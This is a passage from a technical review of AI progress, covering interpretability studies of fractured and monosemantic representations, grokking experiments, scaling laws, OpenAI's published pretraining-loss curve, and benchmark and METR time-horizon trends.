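separate estimates: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

one joint estimate: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

At the start of training, the model's activations were spread over about 100 dimensions. By the end, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variation. By the same measure, a separate estimate for each process would need 10 dimensions in total, while a joint estimate would need 135. Each process also had its own set of directions, almost at right angles to the others, so changing the estimate for one process barely affected the rest. Larger models showed the same pattern, even though they had plenty of room for the joint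 estimate.

Shai and colleagues then randomly replaced some of the tokens, so that tracking the processes separately would lose information. The models' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. When many tokens were replaced, the representations later expanded and recovered the lost accuracy, but when few were replaced, they stayed close to the compact version. Transformers therefore seem biased towards tracking processes separately, even when this makes their predictions worse.

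This is strong evidence against the idea that gradient descent naturally entangles things. It is weaker evidence about fracture, because Shai and colleagues measured how the model stores its estimates, not how it computes them. Othello-GPT, for example, stores a tidy board but seems to compute it with a mass of local rules. The artificial world was also made of five neat parts, unlike real text. Shai and colleagues argue that an LLM is under even more pressure to separate its knowledge into parts, since a joint representation of all of it would never fit. That seems right, but it doesn't establish which parts an LLM would form.

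Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found some of this structure in full LLMs, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". They modelled the internal representation of each sentence as a sum of terms, each combining a word with its role as subject, verb or object. This sum explained more than 60% of the variation in the representations of three LLMs with 8 to 20 billion parameters. To that extent, "chef" as the object contributes the same thing to the representation whoever the subject is. However, much of the variation remained unexplained, and the sentences all had the same form, with 77 occupations and only five verbs.

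### Do most neurons have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) rejects the view that neurons mix unrelated jobs, which Cammarata had helped establish. It reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, that treat each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these neuron "poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

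Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons that grow by association. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Other teams have reached compatible results with different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through individual neurons and got descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role or one that clearly dominated, although some were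 polysemantic. Short descriptions of neurons were enough to distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying each neuron has only one job, because a neuron might contribute to unrelated subjects at different times. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 does the same thing in religion and computer security, adding "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

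Bigger models may be less sparse than the percentages suggest. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, a full account of one prediction could be extremely long.

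A network could be fractured even if each of its neurons had a single purpose. Suppose one neuron helps to add only pencils and another helps to add only chickens. Each has one clear job, but the network still holds the concept of addition in two pieces. The Othello rule that starts from a disc on A4 is also easy to interpret, and it is one of the standard examples of a narrow heuristic. Researchers can't measure fracture by examining neurons one at a time, because it depends on how many separate mechanisms do the same work.

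Clean neurons are better, though not conclusive, evidence against entanglement. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that unrelated features probably don't share neurons but do overlap in the residual stream, the running list of values that each layer reads and adds to. The stream has to carry much more information than its size easily allows, so concepts represented by separate neurons could still interfere with each other there.

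### Arithmetic as a test case

Fracture should be easy to recognise in arithmetic, because the correct rules are known and one procedure covers every sum. Kumar and colleagues cite two studies of how LLMs do arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that LLMs often use a collection of heuristics, such as rules that apply only when a number falls within a certain range. Anthropic found that when Claude adds 36 and 59, part of the computation is a rough estimate that something near 40 plus something near 50 is around 92.

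The estimate of 92 is not exact, so some other part of the network must have helped produce the answer, 95. A mechanism that worked out only the last digit, 5, would be enough, since 95 is the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. Combining an estimate with the last digit would be a reasonable way to add. The schoolbook method of carrying from one column to the next suits pencil and paper better than a network with a fixed number of layers. A network can therefore add differently from people without being fractured. The rules that apply only within certain ranges are better evidence of fracture, because they are tied to particular numbers.

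Small networks trained on nothing but arithmetic can learn a compact general method. Neel Nanda and others took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The network represents each number x as an angle on a circle, θₓ = 2πx/p, where p is the number at which counting starts again. To add two numbers it adds their angles, using a standard identity from trigonometry:

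cos(θₓ + θᵧ) = cos θₓ cos θᵧ − sin θₓ sin θᵧ

The wrapping needs no extra rule, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started. The same few operations work for every pair of numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark, makes a similar claim about LLMs.

These findings don't contradict each other, since a network can contain both a general method and a set of shortcuts. The networks' training also differed. The small network was trained on one operation until it had little left to improve, while an LLM learns arithmetic from prices, dates, recipes and textbooks, and a shortcut that works for prices lowers its loss right away. The practical question is whether further training replaces such shortcuts with a general method, as sometimes happens in small networks.

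### Grokking, or learning the rule late

Grokking is a delayed jump from memorisation to generalisation. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on vacation. The network had long since memorised its training problems and seemed to have stopped improving, but then it suddenly began to solve problems that were not in its training data.

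*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this with division modulo 97, in which 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 97 × 96 = 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half of them and tested it on the rest. In one typical run, it answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000.

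Anyone who had stopped at step 10,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise. The change inside the network was much less sudden, with blurred and partial versions of the final, regular patterns visible well before the jump. The training included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights and so favours a simple solution over a long list of memorised answers.

Sheppard and colleagues wanted to strengthen that preference. They added a small second network, a unified factored organizer (UFO), which has to compress the main network's activations into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Regular patterns survive this compression and arbitrary ones don't. The main network then learns to reduce a combined loss:

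total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets how much regularity counts. The UFO learns only from the activations it already reconstructs best, so the main network has to make the others more regular. The fastest versions compressed attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. One kind of UFO compresses a single attention weight across all the problems, and the other compresses a whole layer's attention weights for one problem at a time.

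| Training method | Median steps to generalise | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and UFO across a layer | 13,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| UFO across problems only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| UFO across a layer only | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |

With weight decay, the best UFO made grokking about 12 times faster in training steps, though each step takes more computation because of the second network. This version also needs a fixed place for every possible problem, which is feasible for 9,312 divisions but not for language. The layer version scales better and still made grokking 7.5 times faster. Part of the gain seems to come from compression alone, since a layer UFO with untrained random weights made grokking three times faster.

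Sheppard and colleagues also applied UFOs to a Picbreeder butterfly. Successful runs produced more symmetrical neurons than ordinary gradient descent, though results varied from run to run and the butterfly's body was slightly less accurate. Kumar and colleagues had suspected that such patterns might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but gradient descent can evidently produce at least some of them if the loss rewards regularity.

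### Can more training cure fragmentation?

The grokking results are strong evidence that gradient descent can replace memorised pieces with a rule, but they are less encouraging about LLMs. Modular division has one exact rule, and the network was trained on half of all possible problems. In earlier experiments that Sheppard and colleagues cite, the number of steps needed to grok grew exponentially as the training data shrank. An LLM's training text has only a handful of documents on many subjects, and almost none on new research.

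Merging several rules may also be harder than replacing memorised answers. A network that has only memorised fails on every new problem, so learning a general rule greatly improves its predictions. But if a network has fifty narrow rules that cover nearly everything, it already predicts well, and merging them would barely lower its loss. Weight decay and UFOs are promising because they push such a network to change even when its answers are right, but nobody has shown that UFOs work on an LLM.

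Sheppard and colleagues suggest that LLMs may have unified representations of well-covered subjects and fractured ones of rare subjects. They point to studies that found regular, curved arrangements of activations for counting, colours and the days of the week. They also cite a contrasting finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when a prompt was changed in ways that did not affect its meaning. Their explanation fits both results and GPT-4's success with chickens, but it remains a guess until someone compares common and rare subjects inside the same model.

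### Three levels of understanding in one model

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to describe such a mixed picture without asking whether a model understands or not. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of internal mechanism:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features that represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and that the model can update when the world changes.
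- Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that connects many facts through a rule, like the circle that replaces a table of sums.

There is strong evidence that full-size LLMs have conceptual understanding, and the neuron studies of 2026 have added to it. The evidence about their knowledge of facts is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so the model's knowledge of it is spread out but not arbitrary. However, the reversal curse suggests that some links work in only one direction. The clearest examples of principled understanding come from small networks trained on a single task.

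A model that reaches a higher level still keeps the mechanisms below it. Beckmann and Queloz stress that memorised passages, shortcuts and general circuits coexist in the same model and often work in parallel. This could explain potemkins, since a model might recall a definition through one mechanism and apply the concept through another. A model may also have a general circuit for adding and still use a shortcut for most sums, so finding the circuit isn't enough to judge whether its knowledge is shallow or unified. Researchers would also need to know how often it uses each method. Sheppard and colleagues say that researchers still need better measures of fracture, and that these will have to keep changing as developers train new models on the tasks that revealed fracture in old ones.

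## The record of pretraining loss

Pretraining loss reveals less about how a model works than a circuit does, but it is far easier to measure. Developers track it throughout training and calculate it with the same formula for tiny networks and frontier models. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether pretraining has stopped improving predictions. It is much less useful for judging whether a model's knowledge is shallow, since the taxi models predicted turns almost perfectly without a coherent map.

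### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's loss to its size and the amount of text it trains on. Developers use such laws to plan an expensive run from a series of cheap ones. A common form is:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the loss, and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
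- E is the irreducible loss, the part that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text.
- A and a describe the loss that comes from the model being too small. A sets its size, and a sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows.
- B and b do the same for the loss that comes from having too little text.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For their own model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The constants depend on the text and the tokenizer, so a loss of 1.94 on one data set can't be compared with a loss of 0.9 on another.

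Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, which researchers call compute. If developers divide compute sensibly between a bigger model and more text, the reducible loss (the part above E) falls approximately as a power of compute. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of about −0.05, though for the total loss. With that exponent, ten times the compute would cut the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89.

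| Compute | Reducible loss | Cut from the row above | Extra compute needed for the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | | |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 | 900 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 | 9,000 |

The reducible loss falls by the same 11% from each row to the next. On a graph with ordinary axes, the loss drops at the left edge and then looks almost flat, which a reader could easily mistake for a plateau. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the same numbers form a straight line. At this rate, halving the reducible loss would take about a million times the compute. Hoffmann's constants imply faster improvement, with an exponent of about −0.15. Ten times the compute would then cut the reducible loss by 30%, and halving it would take about 90 times the compute.

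The law therefore predicts a flattening curve. A loss clearly above the predicted line would be evidence that pretraining had stopped working. Progress from year to year also depends on how fast compute grows. A developer that multiplies its compute by ten every year gets an 11% cut in loss each time, whereas one that adds the same number of chips each year gets smaller and smaller cuts. Loss could level off because budgets stopped growing, even if the law held exactly.

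### Why text could run out

The formula also shows why a shortage of text would matter. If D can't grow, the term B/Dᵇ stays the same however large the model becomes. With Hoffmann's constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have a loss of 1.85. A model ten times Chinchilla's size, trained on ten times as much text, would reach 1.81 with a hundred times Chinchilla's compute.

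The amount of text people write grows far less than tenfold each year. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would probably use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers also train on more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that makes the best use of training compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, estimate that some frontier models use up to 100 times that ratio. Developers do this because a smaller model trained for longer costs more to train but less to run, and they run their models a great deal, both for customers and during reinforcement learning.

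Developers can get more out of the same text, contrary to what the argument assumes. They can train on it several times, filter out the junk, or have models write new training text, called synthetic data. But a developer that filters out most of the text has to repeat the rest dozens of times, and Patel and Han point to evidence that this works less well than training on a larger set of lower average quality.

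### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that new pretraining runs had disappointed the companies behind them. The Information wrote that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. The articles relied largely on unnamed insiders and gave a shortage of good new text as one reason for the disappointing results. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

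A model can disappoint because its loss is higher than the scaling law predicted, or because it is less useful than people had hoped even though its loss matches the prediction. The press reports mostly didn't specify which had happened, and outsiders couldn't check because the companies kept their losses secret.

### Thirteen OpenAI models

The losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 allowed a partial check. Cotra and Denain of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, count 13 models, all measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. The loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except in GPT-4.5. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of a later Anthropic post, gives the loss as about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5.

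Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because a program that predicts a file well can also store it in less space. With GPT-4o's predictions, 1,000 tokens of OpenAI's code would take up about 163 bytes. The larger GPT-4.5 would reduce that only slightly, to about 158.

It is harder to say whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the scaling law. If it used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, an 11% cut in the reducible loss would have brought the total down to about 0.81 if all of the loss was reducible, but only to about 0.87 if two thirds of it was irreducible. The actual figure of 0.876 is clearly worse than the first prediction but roughly matches the second. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably in settling the question.

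The models that followed GPT-4.5 went back to a loss close to GPT-4's. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5. OpenAI had shown by early 2025 that it could reach a lower loss with a larger model, then spent most of a year releasing models that didn't match it. That part of the flat stretch reflects what OpenAI chose to release more than what pretraining could do. The 2024 reports were broadly right that OpenAI's pretraining was making little progress, but many readers concluded from them that pretraining had reached its limit, which looks wrong after 2026.

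Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. On the steeper line, OpenAI needed less than six months to match the whole decline from late 2022 to February 2026. The fit excludes an internal OpenAI model whose loss is even lower.

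The exact ratio is uncertain, because the steeper line covers less than a year and only some of the 13 models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports a range of four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. The steeper decline also can't continue for long, because at 0.156 a year the loss would reach zero in about five years, which would require real code to be perfectly predictable.

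### What could explain the fall

The simplest candidate explanation is greater compute. The loss fell by 0.156 from 0.90, or about 17%. If all the loss is reducible and the exponent is −0.05, OpenAI would have needed about 45 times as much compute within a year, which is hard to believe. With an exponent of −0.15, it would have needed only about 3.5 times as much. Any irreducible loss raises both figures. The published numbers aren't enough to determine whether bigger runs account for much of the fall or rather little of it.

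Better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, since they let developers reach a given loss with fewer operations. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is enough to train a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens. Public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, so outsiders have probably attributed to hardware some of the gains that came from better methods.

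Kaplan's remarks are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's loss, because they concern the capabilities of Anthropic's models, which include gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need compute to find out which ideas work, so it is difficult to separate the contribution of chips from that of algorithms.

AI systems may have helped find the improvements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how much such help matters, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

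The timing is weak evidence against AI help being the main cause at OpenAI. A model released around the break in early 2026 must have started training months earlier, using even older ideas, so any AI that contributed dates from 2025. Pachocki also seems to expect the largest effect to come later. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), he thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

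gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and use chips that it had bought in the meantime. gw also estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves room for another large run of three to four months. gw does not claim that this account is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out.

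Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, helps test this account. If OpenAI's fall came mainly from a backlog, a company without one should show a steadier decline. Techkoll reports that METR found roughly this pattern. Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat, and the faster fall in 2026 is less clear for Anthropic. The two companies use different data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

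The delayed improvements therefore probably explain a large part of the sudden acceleration in OpenAI's progress. They can't explain why Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so some of the speed-up may have had a more general cause. If the acceleration came mainly from this backlog, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, whereas growing help from AI would keep it falling fast for longer.

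### How reliable the measurements are

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. This matters less than it would in an opinion poll, because every model predicts the same tokens. If the set contains unusually difficult files, they raise the loss of every model and leave the trend mostly intact. Very small differences, such as 0.002 between two models, may still be due to chance.

The content of the set is a bigger concern. A model that trains on more code will predict code better, even if it has learned nothing new about medicine or law. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who has written about AI scaling, objected that recent models train with more focus on code, which would exaggerate their progress on this measure. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix among the things developers adjust to improve pretraining. Patel and Han had the same difficulty when they trained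 models on different data, and they decided not to compare them by their loss on a fixed data set.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence that a model that predicts code well generally predicts other text well too. Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and Ivanov's main result, a link between loss and capability, hardly depended on which one he used. But strongly correlated losses can still fall at different rates. OpenAI's loss on code could have fallen twice as fast as its loss on novels while the models kept the same order on both.

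The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o also makes their losses per token hard to compare. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and a total loss of 900, or 0.90 per token. If a new tokenizer cuts the file into 950 tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of 0.947 per token. Researchers avoid this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes, but OpenAI's graph may not do so.

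Correcting for the new tokenizer would make the early progress look better, since the tokenizer would have hidden some of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the effect were as large as in this example, the decline before 2026 would be about 0.036 a year, and the later fall would be four times as fast instead of seven. The switch to GPT-4o's tokenizer can't have caused the fall in 2026, because it happened almost two years earlier.

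Ord also worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but doesn't rule it out. Anthropic also found a decline when it measured its models on its own code, which makes it less likely that the shape is entirely an artefact. But both companies may have shifted their training towards code at about the same time, which would bend both curves. The most reasonable conclusion is that prediction of code did improve faster in 2026, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much faster prediction of everything else improved.

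A company could also change a model's loss without changing what the model can do. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss because it assigns zero probability to some tokens, but could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. oaoage reports that Anthropic makes a milder objection, that the training set-up and test format can shift the numbers. This matters most if regulators or companies adopt loss as a limit, as Pachocki suggests, because developers would then have a reason to keep loss high.

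### Similar loss, different capability

OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss stayed flat. The figures that oaoage reproduces from Kaplan's post include four models from 2024 and 2025. The capability scores come from an index called AECI. Its values are close to those of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch AI scores o1 at 143 and o3 at 147.

| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score (AECI) |
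|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which changes a model after developers have measured its pretraining loss. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, an outside attempt to reconstruct how OpenAI's models are related, describes most of them as modifications of one another and says OpenAI created its reasoning models by further training existing base models. If o1 started from the same base model as GPT-4o, their losses are equal because the graph plots one measurement twice. The flat stretch in OpenAI's graph may then contain fewer separate pretraining runs than points.

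Claude models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5, by contrast, was a bigger base model without o3's training in reasoning. It scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, so better pretraining raised the score, but by less than reinforcement learning did. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI probably also changed how it trained GPT-4.5 into an assistant.

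Ivanov estimated how much open-weight reasoning models improve without any change in loss. His formula predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, corrected for tokenizer differences. It fits the 19 models well (R² = 0.90). Between January 2025 and July 2026, the score of models with equal loss rose by about 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress happened without a change in loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

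Those figures may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, and release date reflects everything that changed over time, not just reinforcement learning. The figures still make it hard to argue that capability depends on pretraining alone. The gains at equal loss could come from new skills or from better access to what the base model had already stored, and loss can't distinguish the two. As an example of better access, Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models recall facts they otherwise could not.

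The mismatch reversed in 2026. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in trend. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer. A model that gets better at working through thousands of tokens can score higher on benchmarks without predicting any single token much better. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this way and its later ones mainly through pretraining, overall capability could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. This explanation fits the numbers, but METR presents it as a hypothesis in a note that has had less review than its reports.

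Anyone who predicts a plateau from the loss therefore has to explain why capability rose steadily through both periods. So does an optimist who expects the steep fall in loss to produce an equally steep rise in capability.

### Better data or better design

Published loss curves don't show what made pretraining more efficient. Patel and Han investigated this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text or the reverse. They couldn't compare the results by loss, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

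At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from 2019 text to 2025 text made training 12.0 times as efficient, meaning that a model could reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Improvements in model design made training 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, and together they would come to about 44-fold over six years, or nearly a doubling every year.

The training data changed greatly. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web and filtered it with tools such as classifiers trained to predict which pages would improve a model. What people call algorithmic progress may therefore include a lot of work on choosing text.

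Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly mattered. Much of the research on design made larger runs possible by preventing training from becoming unstable, running out of memory or becoming too slow. An experiment with small models misses most of this benefit, because small models rarely have these problems. It may also overstate the value of data, because bad text harms a small model, which has limited capacity, more than a large one, which can still learn from the good parts of a dataset with a lot of mediocre text. The experiment used about ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ operations, so its ratio of 3.24 between data and design is a weak guide to frontier models.

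If better data has driven most of the progress, the argument that text is running out becomes more serious. There is a limit to how much developers can gain by choosing better text from a fixed stock, and the internet isn't growing as fast as their budgets. Patel and Han say that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data proved to be of limited use. They didn't test synthetic data, and they have no particular reason to expect it to fail. They also mention an argument by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up the search for better data, because much of that work is training models on different mixtures and seeing which does best.

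OpenAI's loss on code fell in 2026, so a shortage of text had not stopped progress there. But synthetic data should work best for code, because a program can run what a model writes and discard whatever fails. Most history, law and everyday advice can't be checked this way. The OpenAI and Anthropic curves both measure the prediction of code, so they can't show whether pretraining is still improving as quickly on subjects where developers depend on what people have already written.

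## Trends in benchmark scores and task length

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, whereas most users want to know which tasks it can do. A single benchmark can't track this for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out that scores near 0% are just as uninformative, since they don't distinguish a bad model from a much worse one. Researchers have dealt with this by combining many benchmarks into one score, or by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

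### Combining benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies on models that have taken more than one test. Suppose an old model scored 40% on an easy benchmark and a new one scored 60% on a hard benchmark. Their scores aren't comparable, but a third model that took both benchmarks shows how much harder the second one is. Exam boards use the same idea, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form:

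P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the test, and a measures how sharply success depends on ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model three units above it 95%. The researchers find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

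Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out about 14 months apart, a gain of roughly 17 points a year. The formula also uses a single number for a model's ability, although a model may be much better at algebra than at editing an essay.

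### Measuring tasks by human time

METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the time horizon as a measure with a more natural meaning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve:

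P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the ECI formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, but METR bases difficulty on how long people take, while Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

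A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, so the horizon doesn't show that a model can do anything a person can do in five hours. The people METR hires know as little about each project as a new employee would, so someone familiar with the code would often be quicker.

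| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 to 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on the new one, so the choice of tasks affects the trend.

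In November 2026, METR replaced this set with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase every year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who expected fast progress, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March, when she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

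### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the coding test WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging in speed from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one. Epoch AI therefore fitted the curves only to the earlier models and compared the curves' predictions for the next six months with what happened. It then added another model to the data and repeated the test. It also tried four ways of selecting the data, partly because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress.

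On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted results nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data how fast the acceleration was. It is also unclear whether reasoning itself caused it, because developers began using much more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer within the same few months.

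The steady trend on WeirdML may be misleading. The data included only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

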